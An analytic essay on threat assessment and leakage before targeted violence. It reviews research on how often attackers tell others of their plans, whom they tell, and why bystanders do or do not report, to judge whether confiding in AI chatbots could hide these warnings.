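# Whether confiding in AI chatbots hides the warning signs of planned violence

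## Threat assessment, the pathway to violence and the meaning of leakage

Targeted violence is violence that someone plans in advance against a chosen person, group or place. Examples include assassinations, school shootings and many workplace attacks. People who plan such violence often tell someone beforehand, and those who try to prevent it depend on that person coming forward. People planning an attack can now also confide in AI chatbots. To judge whether this hides warnings that a friend, relative or colleague would otherwise have heard, we need to know what the warnings are and what people do with them.

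### What threat assessment does

Threat assessment is the practice of finding, evaluating and managing people who may be moving towards targeted violence. The US Secret Service pioneered it to protect presidents and other officials. In the 1990s the Service studied all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American since 1949. Researchers collected court, police and medical records on each person and interviewed 24 of them. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) turned the results into a guide for local police. Schools, universities and employers have since adopted the approach.

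Threat assessment differs from predicting how dangerous a person is in general. A parole board or hospital usually assesses violence risk at a scheduled point and gives weight to the person's history and diagnosis. A threat assessor starts from an event, such as a threat or worrying conduct, and asks whether the person is now moving towards harming a particular target. *A directory of threat assessment models*, a review of 22 working models by Seaward, Marchment and Gill, notes that threat assessors have less time and less information.

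A general score would have worked poorly for Fein and Vossekuil's subjects, who were between 16 and 73 years old. Almost half had attended college or graduate school, and few had been arrested for a violent crime. Later attackers had worse records. *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015* (Meloy and Amman, 2016) found a history of criminal violence in 28 of the 36 attackers for whom information was available. Even so, a profile cannot reliably identify attackers. Attacks are so rare that nearly everyone who fits any profile will never attack anybody, and some attackers will not fit it. Assessors therefore look at what a person is doing and whether it is changing.

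### The pathway to violence

Fein and Vossekuil concluded that almost none of the attacks were impulsive. The idea developed over weeks, months or years, while the person considered targets, read about earlier assassins, made plans and sometimes rehearsed. Calhoun and Weston divided this process into stages in a 2003 handbook on threat management. Meloy's *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures* (2011) lists six stages: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach, and attack. Bulling and Scalora's *Threat Assessment Glossary* (2013) defines most of these terms.

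Daniel loses his warehouse job after his manager reports him for drinking on shift. He has a grievance once he feels wronged and the wrong takes on a deeply personal meaning, such as a mission or a need for revenge. Many people carry a grievance like this for years and go no further. Ideation begins when Daniel comes to see violence as an acceptable and useful response to his grievance. His outward behavior does not have to change at this point.

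Next he researches and plans the attack, working out when the manager comes and goes and reading about men who attacked their former workplaces. In the preparation stage he obtains a weapon. In the last days he also makes a will and writes a letter explaining himself. Calhoun and Weston call this final act behaviour. Breach means getting past whatever protects the target, in this case the staff entrance, and the attack is the attempt itself.

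Real cases don't always follow the pathway neatly. George Sodini, who shot three women dead at a gym near Pittsburgh in August 2009, had made a false start months before. Some attackers skip the pathway almost entirely, and threat assessment can do little to stop them. In 2003, a man who fantasised about killing someone famous killed Anna Lindh, the Swedish foreign minister, after happening to meet her in a department store. Meloy reports that a thorough investigation found no sign of planning.

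### Leakage and the other warning behaviours

Leakage is one kind of warning behaviour, a change in conduct that suggests a rising risk of targeted violence. Mary Ellen O'Toole of the FBI introduced the term in a 2000 study of school violence. She used it for any clue to feelings, fantasies or intentions that might signal an attack, including doodles and tattoos, so it covered a good deal of ordinary adolescent behaviour. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) narrowed the term to "communication to a third party of an intent to do harm to a target".

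Under the narrower definition, Daniel leaks when he tells his sister that the manager will not live to see Christmas, but not when he complains about the manager for an hour or buys the weapon. Leakage can be vague or specific, and deliberate or accidental. Meloy and O'Toole include letters, diaries, blogs and means of communication that nobody had yet invented, but they describe third parties as "typically other people", which leaves open whether a chatbot can be one.

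Not all researchers use the 2011 definition of leakage. *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026), an analysis of 319 non-Islamist terrorist attackers by the US research organisation CNA, uses two wider ones. The narrower of the two includes livestreaming the attack, and the broader adds extremist symbols and an obsessive interest in firearms. A livestream comes too late for anyone to prevent the attack, and an interest in guns is not a statement of intent. Leakage percentages from different studies may therefore cover different behaviours.

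Meloy and O'Toole treated leakage as one of eight warning behaviours that Meloy had listed with three colleagues. The descriptions of "energy burst" and "last resort" below also draw on a training sheet from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services.

| Warning behaviour | What it is | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning, preparation or carrying out of an attack | He notes the manager's hours and obtains a weapon |
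| Fixation | An increasingly unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause | He talks about little except the manager |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or the agent of a cause, or identifying with earlier attackers | He admires a man who shot his colleagues |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, that tests the ability to do it | He starts a fist fight, the first of his life |
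| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target, even if harmless in itself, usually in the last days or weeks | He drives past the warehouse every day |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm the target | He tells his sister that the manager will not see Christmas |
| Last resort | Growing desperation, in word or deed, with violence as the only way left | He loses his flat and says he has no choice any more |
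| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or to the police beforehand | None: the manager hears nothing from him |

These behaviours are useful only if other people notice them. *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence* (Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues, 2025) examined the court and police files on 11 attacks at German schools between 1999 and 2013. Its timings include only behaviour that somebody noticed before the attack, not evidence such as diaries that came to light afterwards. In every case, people had noticed some other warning behaviour before the first leakage. Fixation and identification came earliest, usually years before the attack, and energy bursts came last. The first leakage came between 70 days and nearly six years before the attack.

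So leakage comes after other warning signs but is much clearer than they are. A boy's absorption in past school shootings looks like a warning mainly to someone who also knows what is going wrong in his life, whereas a statement of intent needs less interpreting. Ahlig and colleagues also found that 37 per cent of the warning behaviours were observable but went unnoticed. Their sample was small, and they had no comparison group of pupils who behaved in the same way and harmed no one.

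*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) did have a comparison group. It surveyed 257 people, recruited online, who admitted to having threatened someone with violence. Of the 133 who went on to commit or attempt violence, 81 (61%) had also leaked their intent to a third party, compared with 17 (14%) of the 124 who did not become violent. But when the researchers tested all eight warning behaviours together, the best predictors were pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression, and leakage did not improve the prediction. The data were self-reported and the violence could be as slight as a shove, so the figures can't be applied to planned killings. The findings are consistent with how assessors treat leakage, as a reason to look into what the person has done.

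### Why silence towards the target is no reassurance

A directly communicated threat goes to the target or the authorities, while leakage goes to someone else. Daniel's manager receives no threat, and people who attack public figures usually don't threaten their targets directly either.

In Fein and Vossekuil's study, none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target. Of all 83 people studied, including those who came close to attacking, fewer than a tenth had threatened the target or the police. But two-thirds had told relatives, friends or colleagues, or written in a diary, something that suggested they were considering an attack. Meloy also reports no direct threats before 24 attacks on western European politicians, though conspicuous warning behaviours preceded nearly half of them. In Meloy and Amman's later American cases, 2 of the 39 attackers for whom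 data were available had threatened the target.

A protection unit that opened a file only when a threat arrived would have missed all 43 of those attackers. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat from posing one, and notes that some people who pose a threat never make any. Meloy's explanation is that a threat puts the target on guard, so someone who means to succeed has reason to keep quiet.

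People who make threats can still be dangerous, and Meloy complains that some professionals concluded otherwise from the early research. In the five studies he cites, between 21 and 41 per cent of those who directly threatened a public figure later approached one, though most approaches are not attacks. He also cites an Australian study of 613 people who had threatened to kill. Within ten years, courts had convicted 44 per cent of them of further violent offences, and 19 people of homicide.

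The public-figure pattern does not hold everywhere. Ten of the 11 German school attackers had made a direct threat, though Ahlig and colleagues counted any death threat against a person, even if the attacker did not go on to harm that person. Threats also predict violence better when the person making the threat has a closer relationship with the target. An assessor should take a threat seriously but find almost no reassurance in the absence of one.

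### From a report to a managed case

Most threat assessment begins with a report. Fein and Vossekuil give the example of a man who calls the police about a tenant in his building. When he went to fix her toilet, he saw walls covered in posters of a film actor. Another tenant has since told him that the woman said she and the actor would both be dead within a week, and he has read that the actor is coming to the city. Each fact alone would be easy to dismiss, but he calls because he happens to know all of them.

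According to the U.S. Secret Service National Threat Assessment Center's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units*, bystanders saw the attacker's behaviour in many past cases and some tried to report it, but many communities lack a proper system for acting on these reports. It is good practice for a threat assessment team to include several professions, typically police officers, mental health staff, lawyers and social workers. The team's first job is to separate the few reports that may point to real danger from the many that do not.

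The team then gathers information from as many sources as it lawfully can. It may check police and health records, look at what the person has posted online, and interview relatives, colleagues, the target and the person concerned. No single witness sees everything. Meloy and O'Toole observe that a relative may notice the weapon while a colleague hears what the person says.

Their account of Matti Saari shows what happens when different people hold separate warning signs and nobody puts them together. Finnish police interviewed him in September 2008 about videos of himself at a shooting range. His gun was licensed and he had broken no law, so they let him keep it, and the next day he killed ten people at his college. Months earlier he had told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting, but she thought he was joking. If the police had known about that remark,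 they would have seen the videos very differently.

The recommended method for assessing risk is structured professional judgement. The assessor works through a set list of factors and then reaches a conclusion, rather than relying on instinct or adding up a score. Fein and Vossekuil's list covers the potential attacker, recent events in that person's life, the situation (including whether people nearby encourage or tolerate violence) and the target's vulnerability. Teams usually express the result as a level of concern, since the facts are incomplete and keep changing.

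Managing the case can mean treatment, supervision, a safety plan for the target, or keeping watch on the person. Many such actions never lead to an arrest or conviction, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Mitigating Targeted Violence in Our Communities*, and waiting while monitoring the person is often the best course. For Daniel, a team might arrange treatment for his drinking, have the warehouse tighten security at its entrances, and review the case every few weeks. Seaward and colleagues' directory was not designed to measure how many attacks this kind of work prevents.

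Threat assessment cannot begin while the plan exists only in Daniel's head. Some teams search online for signs of trouble without waiting for a referral, but they too need something to find. Almond and colleagues state that threat assessment does not work when a person gives no discernible signal before the act.

Suppose Daniel says nothing to anyone. His old colleagues know about the grievance, but it sounds like anyone's complaint about being sacked. No one can see the ideation, he does his research alone, and the weapon may be a legal purchase. Andrew Kehoe, who killed 45 people when he bombed a school in Bath, Michigan, in 1927, apparently told no one of his intentions. When people asked about explosions on his land, he said he was experimenting with dynamite. Because they didn't know what he intended, his conduct seemed merely odd. The first person certain to notice something about Daniel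 might be whoever is at the staff entrance when he arrives to attack. A remark to his sister during the ideation stage could give a threat assessment team months of warning, provided that she passes it on.

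## How often attackers tell someone, and whom they tell

In most studies, more than half of attackers told someone what they had in mind. The figures range from 47 to 87 per cent. Much of the variation comes from differences in which attackers researchers studied and what they counted as telling. Which of these conversations a chatbot could replace depends on who the listeners were and how and when they heard.

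### The main counts

The most familiar figure comes from the Safe School Initiative, a study of 37 attacks at American schools that the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published in 2002. In 81 per cent of the attacks, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. The Secret Service studied school attacks again in 2019 and found that 66 per cent of attackers had communicated their intent, according to Campus Safety's *10 Key Findings from the U.S. Secret Service’s Targeted School Violence Report*. The later measure is narrower, because other people can learn of a plan without the attacker telling them.

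Lone-actor terrorists, who attack without orders from a group, also tend to tell people. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned such attacks and found that family or friends knew of the specific intent in 64 per cent of cases. Schuurman and colleagues (2018) found that 86 per cent of 55 lone actors had told others of their extremist convictions, though not necessarily of a plan to attack. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) summarises both studies and adds a new one, based on US court records of 31 people inspired by Islamic State (IS).

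Research on mass shooters largely covers American cases. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) puts the United States' share of the world's public mass shootings at 16 to 26 per cent, so the counts in this section leave out most cases. Silver, Horgan and Gill (2018) studied public mass murderers. The FBI (2018) studied active shooters, meaning people who open fire on others in a public place, however many die. *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?* (Lankford, Adkins and Madfis, 2019) reports both results and looks closely at the 15 deadliest American cases over 20 years. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers the longest period, and *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) has the newest count.

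| Study | People or attacks studied | Source of data | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe School Initiative | 37 US school attacks | Official records and some interviews with attackers | Another person knew of the idea or plan | 81% |
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone-actor terrorists, including plotters | Open sources such as news reports | Family or friends knew of the specific intent | 64% |
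| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 lone-actor terrorists | Open sources and some primary records | Telling others of extremist convictions | 86% |
| Silver and colleagues | 115 US public mass murderers, 1990–2014 | Open sources | Any leakage, written or spoken | 58% |
| FBI | 63 US active shooters, 2000–2013 | Police investigation files | Expressing violent thoughts or intent | 56% |
| Lankford and colleagues | 15 deadliest US public mass shootings, 1998–2018 | Official reports, earlier research, news reports | Expressing violent thoughts or intent | 87% |
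| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass shooters, 1966–2019 | Public records, news reports, attackers' own writings | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | 47% |
| Rose and Morrison | 31 IS-inspired plotters and attackers in the US, 2014–2019 | Court records, with news reports to fill gaps | Expressing support for violence, intent or details of a plan | 84% |
| Schildkraut and colleagues | 175 US mass shooters with known warning signs, 1999–2024 | Official records first, then news reports | Communicating violent thoughts, intentions or plans | 86% |

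### Why the figures differ

The 2021 and 2026 studies of American mass shooters report very different rates of leakage, 47 and 86 per cent, mainly because they chose cases differently. Schildkraut and colleagues identified 370 shootings by 378 people, but analysed only the 171 shootings in which they found warning signs. That leaves out many attackers who told nobody. Even if none of the people left out had leaked, at least 150 of the 378 did, or 40 per cent, which is much closer to the 47 per cent that Peterson and colleagues found.

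Rates of explicit talk about a shooting are also similar in the two studies. In the older study, 35 of the 170 attackers (21 per cent) had threatened a shooting. In the newer data, 70 attackers had talked about mass shootings, at least 19 per cent of the full 378. So perhaps half of American mass shooters say something violent beforehand, but far fewer say something that a listener could hardly mistake.

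The reported rate of leakage depends heavily on how it is defined. In Gill and colleagues' study, other people knew of the terrorist's extremist ideology in 79 per cent of cases, but knew specifics of the preparation in only 58 per cent. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a 2024 systematic review, keeps "leakage" for the narrow sense and uses "leaking" for anything observable that reveals an interest in committing an offence, including preparations.

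Coders also have to decide how to treat borderline cases. Lankford and colleagues counted the man behind the 2009 Binghamton shootings as a leaker because he had told a coworker that he would like to shoot the President, although the President was not his target. They counted one of the 2015 San Bernardino attackers because he had once planned other attacks with a neighbour, who bought weapons for those attacks before pulling out. A stricter coder might count neither man as a leaker, which would lower the rate in this sample of 15 from 87 to 73 per cent.

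Some kinds of attacker seem more likely to leak than others. In Peterson and colleagues' data, 12 of the 13 people who attacked a primary or secondary school had leaked, compared with 67 of the other 157 (43 per cent). Eighteen of the 21 attackers aged 20 or under had leaked. A study of schools should therefore produce a higher figure than a study of shootings in general. Leakage was less common when psychosis had played a part in the crime (17 of 51).

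Attackers who kill more people also appear more likely to leak, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from their behaviour and how much from the attention they receive. After removing cases that might overlap with their own, Lankford and colleagues put leakage among the FBI's other active shooters at 52 per cent, far below the rate for the 15 deadliest. The deadliest attacks and school attacks get the most thorough coverage, so investigators are more likely to find an old remark.

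Even a thorough investigation can leave remarks out of the public record. Before the 2012 attack on Sandy Hook Elementary School, someone overheard the attacker threaten to kill children at the school and his mother. Reports by the state's attorney in 2013 and the state's child advocate in 2014 both left out the threats, which the FBI made public only in 2017. A researcher who coded the case in 2015 would have missed them. Schildkraut and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making more than 280 public records requests and collected over 154,000 pages, but such requests cannot recover a remark that the listener never mentioned to anyone.

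### Who hears, and through what medium

Most attackers who leak tell someone they know. Peterson and colleagues recorded one recipient for each of the 79 leakers in their study. Fifteen had told a coworker or boss, 14 a wife or girlfriend, 8 a friend or neighbour, 7 a classmate and 6 a member of their immediate family. Five had told a bartender or waitress. Only three had told a mental health professional, and two had told the police.

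Schildkraut and colleagues had information on who heard or saw the leakage of 134 attackers. Each attacker could be counted under more than one kind of listener. The most common were friends known in person (37 attackers), parents or guardians (35) and coworkers (33). Mental health workers heard from 18 attackers and online friends from 13.

The IS-inspired plotters told different people. Of the 26 who leaked, 21 told people they took for fellow IS sympathisers, 17 told members of the public and only 10 told family or friends. But some of the apparent sympathisers were working for the FBI. Twenty-two of the 26 had talked with an undercover agent or informant, and Rose and Morrison could not tell whether the leakage had attracted the FBI or the FBI had prompted it. They also say some of these conversations might be better described as attack planning. If plotters who told only sympathisers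 are excluded, 22 of the 31 plotters, or 71 per cent, still leaked.

The number of listeners matters too. In the Safe School Initiative, more than one person knew beforehand in 59 per cent of cases, which leaves about 22 per cent in which exactly one person knew. If those attackers had confided in a chatbot instead, nobody would have known. When an attacker would otherwise tell several people, telling a chatbot instead of one of them still leaves someone who could raise the alarm. Schildkraut and colleagues found only one category of listener, such as friends or coworkers, for 40 per cent of the attackers whose listeners they could identify, though a category may contain several people.

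Face-to-face speech is the most common medium. In Peterson and colleagues' data, 52 of the 79 leakers spoke in person, 10 leaked online and 6 leaked by telephone or text message. In the newer data, 121 of the 150 leakers spoke to or texted somebody, 55 posted online to a general audience and 29 wrote online to a particular person. These categories overlap, although 92 attackers used only one channel.

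Terrorists may be open about their sympathies online but keep their plans for private conversation. Among the plotters Rose and Morrison studied, 78 per cent of those who expressed support for violence did so online, compared with 44 per cent of those who stated their intent and 35 per cent of those who gave details of a plan. Those who disclosed intent online mostly used instant messaging, and none used Twitter.

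A chatbot could most easily replace a private remark to one person, such as a partner or an online friend. Threat assessors also have the most trouble finding these remarks themselves, because they depend on the listener to come forward. A public post is harder to replace because it reaches an audience, and so is a request for practical help. One of the IS-inspired plotters asked an FBI informant to buy him a pistol, which a chatbot could not have done, although it could replace a conversation about how to carry out an attack.

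Some attackers write down their thoughts without showing anyone. In Schildkraut and colleagues' data, 19 kept journals and 41 wrote suicide notes, which the researchers recorded separately from leakage. If such a person types the same thoughts into a chatbot, no friend or relative loses a warning. This is an addition, meaning a disclosure to a chatbot that the person would otherwise have made to nobody, or that they also make to people. Counts of leakage cannot show how many additions there might be, because they include only what other people saw or heard.

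Almost all of these figures cover a time before chatbots were widely used. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and only nine of the 171 shootings in the newest study took place in 2023 or 2024. The figures are useful as a baseline but cannot show whether attackers have begun to tell people less.

The spread of the internet, which is a loose comparison for the spread of chatbots, brought no visible fall in leakage. Peterson and colleagues found leakage by 30 of 69 attackers (43 per cent) between 1966 and 1998, and by 49 of 101 (49 per cent) between 1999 and 2019, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But better documentation of recent cases could hide a fall, and people who posted online were still telling other people.

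### How early the listener hears

Researchers know less about when attackers tell someone than about whom they tell. The German school attackers studied by Ahlig and colleagues first leaked their intentions months or years beforehand, but neither of the large American studies reports the interval between leakage and attack. Schildkraut and colleagues found that attackers planned for about ten months on average, but they could date the planning for only 63 of their 175 attackers, and some of those 63 began on the day of the attack.

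Individual cases vary widely, as two described by Lankford and colleagues show. A year before the 2005 shooting at Red Lake, Minnesota, the attacker's school expelled him for threatening to "shoot up the school" on the anniversary of the Columbine massacre. The man who attacked a church in Charleston in 2015 had told a friend his target and motive, that he had been planning the attack for six months, and that he intended to kill himself afterwards.

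*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the 2018 attack on a Pittsburgh synagogue, identifies only one of the attacker's posts on the social network Gab as leakage. He published it about a minute before he began. He counts as a leaker, like the Charleston attacker, though nobody could have used his post to stop him. The overall rate of leakage therefore overstates how often someone had a real chance to act.

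Early remarks give assessors the most time, and they may come before most other warning signs. Schuurman and colleagues found that lone actors often began other preparations only after they had started to leak. If attackers confided in chatbots instead of making early private remarks to people, and leaked only in final public posts, most of the useful warning could disappear while the share of attackers who leaked barely changed.

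### Working backwards from known attackers

All of these studies start with people who attacked or plotted and then search their past. Someone who knows about the attack will find meaning in remarks that seemed unremarkable at the time. Before the 2016 attack on an Orlando nightclub, the attacker asked his wife how bad it would be if someone attacked a club. The question looks like a confession now, but it could have been a comment on the news when he asked it. Rose and Morrison admit that this hindsight bias may have affected their coding, since they already expected terrorists to leak and may have accepted marginal evidence too readily.

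How cases are selected can also inflate the figures. Everyone in Rose and Morrison's sample had been through the courts, so it excludes attackers who died. Only 2 of the 26 leakers had begun their attack, compared with 3 of the 5 who did not leak. With so few cases this proves little, but many plotters may well get caught because they leak. A sample with many foiled plots would then make leakage look more common than it is among people who succeed.

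Other errors lower the figures. Listeners may stay silent out of guilt or fear, and investigators cannot ask a dead attacker whom he told. Nobody knows whether the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

### Why a common sign can be a weak predictor

Even if 80 per cent of mass shooters tell someone beforehand, a person who talks about killing people may still be unlikely to do it. The likelihood depends on how many people talk this way and never attack anyone, which studies of attackers alone cannot measure.

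In a hypothetical country with ten million young men, ten of them, or one in a million, will carry out a mass shooting in the coming year. (Lankford and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than a million people for each public mass shooter.) Eight of the ten tell someone. Of the other young men, 1 per cent say during the year that they want to kill people, whether in anger, in despair or as a joke.

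| | Voices an intent to kill | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attack | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Will not attack | 100,000 | 9,899,990 | 9,999,990 |
| Total | 100,008 | 9,899,992 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 100,008 people who voice an intent to kill, eight will attack, or about one in 12,500. That makes them 80 times more likely to attack than a young man picked at random, so the remark is real evidence. But more than 99.99 per cent of them will never attack, and two of the ten attackers said nothing. If only one harmless young man in a thousand talked this way, the chance that someone who did would attack would still be only about one in 1,250.

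The 1 per cent figure is invented. Nobody has good figures for how many people voice violent intent in a year, but the number is clearly far larger than the number who attack. *The Base Rate Study* surveyed 2,108 members of the public and found that 7.8 per cent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. Several people can witness the same threat, so this is not the share of people who make such threats.

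Comparison groups give a better idea of how much leakage helps to predict violence, and their results are mixed. In *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide*, 67 per cent of the jihadist offenders who committed homicide-related crimes had expressed their intention beforehand, but so had 40 per cent of the comparison group. If 100 of 1,000 such offenders went on to kill, those rates would mean that 67 of the killers and 360 of the other 900 had expressed an intention. Hearing a statement of intent would therefore raise an assessor's estimate of the chance of a killing only from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

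*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* reviews a study in which Challacombe and Lucas compared 30 violent American anti-government extremists with 28 nonviolent ones. Leakage was one of four warning behaviours associated with violence. But when Meloy and colleagues compared school shooters with other pupils who had caused concern, leakage was not among the five warning behaviours that were significantly more common in the shooters. People who have already alarmed others have often said something violent, so another violent remark does little to show which of them will attack.

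Daniel's sister doesn't know these numbers, but she has probably heard other people say they could kill their boss, and nothing came of it. If she decides that Daniel doesn't mean it, she will very probably be right.

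## What bystanders do with what they hear

Daniel's sister is a bystander, meaning someone who hears or sees a warning behaviour and could report it or step in. She can ignore his remark, ask him about it, tell their mother or call the police. If she ignores it, his old manager is no safer than if Daniel had typed the same words to a chatbot and nobody had read them. The protection lost when people confide in a chatbot instead of a person therefore depends on what bystanders do. In past attacks, somebody had usually noticed something was wrong and spoken to the attacker about it, but in most cases nobody told the police.

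### How often people act

In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) looked beyond leakage to any behaviour by the 63 attackers in the FBI's study that had made somebody more than slightly uneasy about the safety of the people around the shooter. All 63 had worried at least one person. Of the 15 who had a spouse or partner, 13 had worried that person, and 11 of the 12 students had worried a schoolmate. In 60 of the 63 cases, something the shooter said had caused at least part of the concern.

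Most of these people had somebody they could have confided in, since 43 lived with someone and 54 had significant face-to-face contact with at least one other person in their last year.

The people who noticed something responded in different ways:

| What at least one person did | Shooters | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it with the shooter | 52 | 83% |
| Did nothing | 34 | 54% |
| Told an authority other than the police | 32 | 51% |
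| Discussed it with a friend or relative | 31 | 49% |
| Told the police | 26 | 41% |

The shares overlap because most shooters had worried several people. They are percentages of shooters rather than bystanders, so we can't conclude that 54 per cent of the people who noticed something kept quiet. Much of the behaviour was also far less alarming than leakage. It included poor performance at work and signs of depression, which few people would think of reporting to the police.

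In *Prior Knowledge of Potential School-Based Violence*, Pollack, Modzeleski and Rooney (2008) went back to the files on the 37 school attacks in the Safe School Initiative and found 198 bystanders with some prior knowledge of the attack itself, as many as 28 for a single attack. The attacker had told 82 per cent of them directly. Where the files showed when the bystander found out, 22 per cent had known for months or years, 59 per cent for days or weeks, and 19 per cent for a few hours or less. Most had time to do something, but only 4 per cent of those who knew tried to talk the attacker out of it, which is about eight people if the figure covers all 198.

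The 4 per cent seems to conflict with the 83 per cent in the FBI files because the two figures measure different things. Silver and colleagues counted a shooter if even one person had raised any concern with him, so a wife asking about his drinking would be enough. The 4 per cent is the share of individual bystanders who tried to prevent the violence.

Both studies also start from attacks that took place, so they leave out every bystander who prevented an attack. Suppose friends hear about 100 plots and report 60, and the police stop 50 of those 60. Of the 50 attacks that still happen, only 10 were reported. A researcher who studied those attacks would find a reporting rate of 20 per cent, when the true rate was 60 per cent.

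The US Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) covers 67 plots against American schools between 2006 and 2018 that never became attacks, mostly because someone noticed something worrying and came forward. Friends, classmates and other peers were most likely to have seen or heard the plotters' communications about the attack. In many of these cases, though, other students had also noticed warning signs and told nobody.

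Displacement, which means confiding in a chatbot instead of a person, could do the most harm in these cases. If a plotter had confided only in a chatbot, the classmate who raised the alarm would have had nothing to report. Studies of completed attacks suggest that displacement may do less harm, since many of the people who heard about those plans did nothing useful with what they knew. We can't learn from either kind of study what share of all disclosures to other people leads someone to act.

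### Why bystanders stay silent

Pollack and colleagues also interviewed 15 people who had known something beforehand about a possible school shooting, nine from schools where a shooting took place and six from schools where one was averted. The researchers had expected two distinct groups, but found so much overlap that they combined them. Some interviewees had come forward unprompted, some had talked only after adults pressed them repeatedly, and some had told nobody. Fifteen people are too few to show how common each reason for silence is, and another 14 people the researchers approached did not take part.

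Several bystanders had not believed what they heard. One recalled that the attacker "kept eating his pizza" while he discussed the plan, and another said the attacker would say violent things and then laugh. Some attackers had made threats for so long that nobody took them seriously any more. Bystanders who heard a specific plan were no better at judging how likely the attack was or how soon it would happen. Others were worried but thought they had more time to decide what to do.

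Bystanders may also assume that someone else is already dealing with the problem. At one school, the attacker had read work aloud in class about harming another student or the school, and about his fascination with bombs and killing. Two students who knew about his threats assumed the staff were dealing with them. The school had disciplined him for having a gun on its premises but had not told the students. One of the two said afterwards that knowing about the gun might have changed how they acted.

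Fear is another reason. Williams, Horgan and Evans (2016) studied it in *Evaluation of a Multi-Faceted, U.S. Community-Based, Muslim-Led CVE Program*, part of research on countering violent extremism (CVE). They asked police officers, religious leaders and residents in Los Angeles and the Washington area who would be the first to notice that someone was considering extremist violence. The consensus was that friends would notice before relatives, clergy or school counsellors. One father said that a young man is on his best behaviour at the mosque or church, and that his family is the last to know.

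This opinion about who would notice may not hold for every kind of attacker. In the FBI files, relatives had noticed something worrying in 68 per cent of cases and friends in 51 per cent.

Williams and colleagues asked 61 people what would stop them from speaking up if a friend or relative seemed to be thinking about violence. The four most common answers were fear of getting the person into trouble, getting into trouble themselves, making the person angry, and being identified as the source. Few said that speaking up would be useless or that they had no time. The answers were much the same whether they imagined telling the police, another relative, or a religious official, so a friendlier listener than the police would not remove the fear.

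In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked people to imagine a friend planning an illegal act that could injure others. Those told to imagine a friendship they cared about a lot were slightly more afraid of damaging it than those told to imagine one they cared about only a little, but the difference did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set for the whole project.

The people most willing to urge the friend to see a counsellor were those with the least fear and those with the most. The researchers suggest that the most fearful may also see the danger as most serious. Their original theory did not include this pattern, and the act people imagined could have been much less serious than a planned killing. Still, the pattern gives some reason to think that close friends who are worried enough will speak up despite the risk to the friendship.

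Identifying closely with someone might also make a person slower to see the danger or act on it. Jarrett (2015), in *What stops people raising the alarm*, quotes a police officer and parent from the earlier interviews who attributed this to wanting "to protect your own". The experiment also tested this idea and found no significant effect.

Fear of the police was especially strong among the 123 people in California and Illinois whom Eisenman, Weine and colleagues interviewed for *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2022). The interviewees discussed what they would do if a friend or relative seemed to be planning an attack. One scenario, similar to Daniel's, concerned Sam, an aggrieved employee who looks up mass shootings at work.

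Many interviewees thought the police might overreact and hurt or even kill the person they reported, especially if he was Black, Latino or mentally ill. White interviewees said this too, though less often. Some feared ruining the life of someone who had never meant what he said, and others feared he would take revenge or attack sooner if he found out about the report. A few worried a report could lead to someone's deportation. Muslim interviewees often said the police already treated their community with suspicion, and one did not even want to search online for advice.

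### What makes a report likely

Almost everyone Eisenman and colleagues interviewed said they would go to the police eventually if the situation was serious enough. A clear plan, a date, a named target, a weapon or a sudden change in behaviour convinced them. It made no difference whether the planned violence was ideological or a workplace attack.

We should not expect people to act this reliably in real life. An interviewer who reads out a scenario about planned violence has already put the scattered signs together, which is much of what a bystander has to do. Daniel's sister has heard one remark, on an ordinary evening, and has to decide for herself whether it is connected to anything else.

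Most interviewees would first search online for advice, ask a friend or relative what to do, and often speak directly to the person who worried them. Many would then consult someone such as a therapist, a religious leader or a social worker. An earlier British study found a similar sequence, in which people often went to the police last. These steps can help a bystander judge the danger and find support, but they take time, and a student who hears about an attack on the morning it is due cannot go through them all.

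Because people wait for a specific plan, they are also least likely to report the early, vague remarks that would give a threat assessment team the most time. CNA's *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) summarises interviews with 97 people in three Canadian cities and describes the same threshold for reporting. It recommends that public campaigns teach a wide range of warning signs, not only those that suggest an attack is close.

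Having an adult to trust also matters, at least for students. Pollack and colleagues found that students willing to come forward tended to have a good relationship with a teacher or another adult, and expected the school to take them seriously. One student who knew about a weapon at school held back because "you get in trouble or interrogated by teachers." Another had heard rumours of a plot at his school, and his report helped avert it. He said it helped that he was not close to the plotters, that his mother supported him, and that everyone treated him kindly afterwards. He was also thinking of the Columbine massacre, and might have hesitated otherwise.

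But a trusted adult can give bad advice. A student at another school felt uneasy after talking with a friend and asked an adult about it. The adult questioned him and told him he did not need to tell anyone. The next day the friend shot and killed several fellow students.

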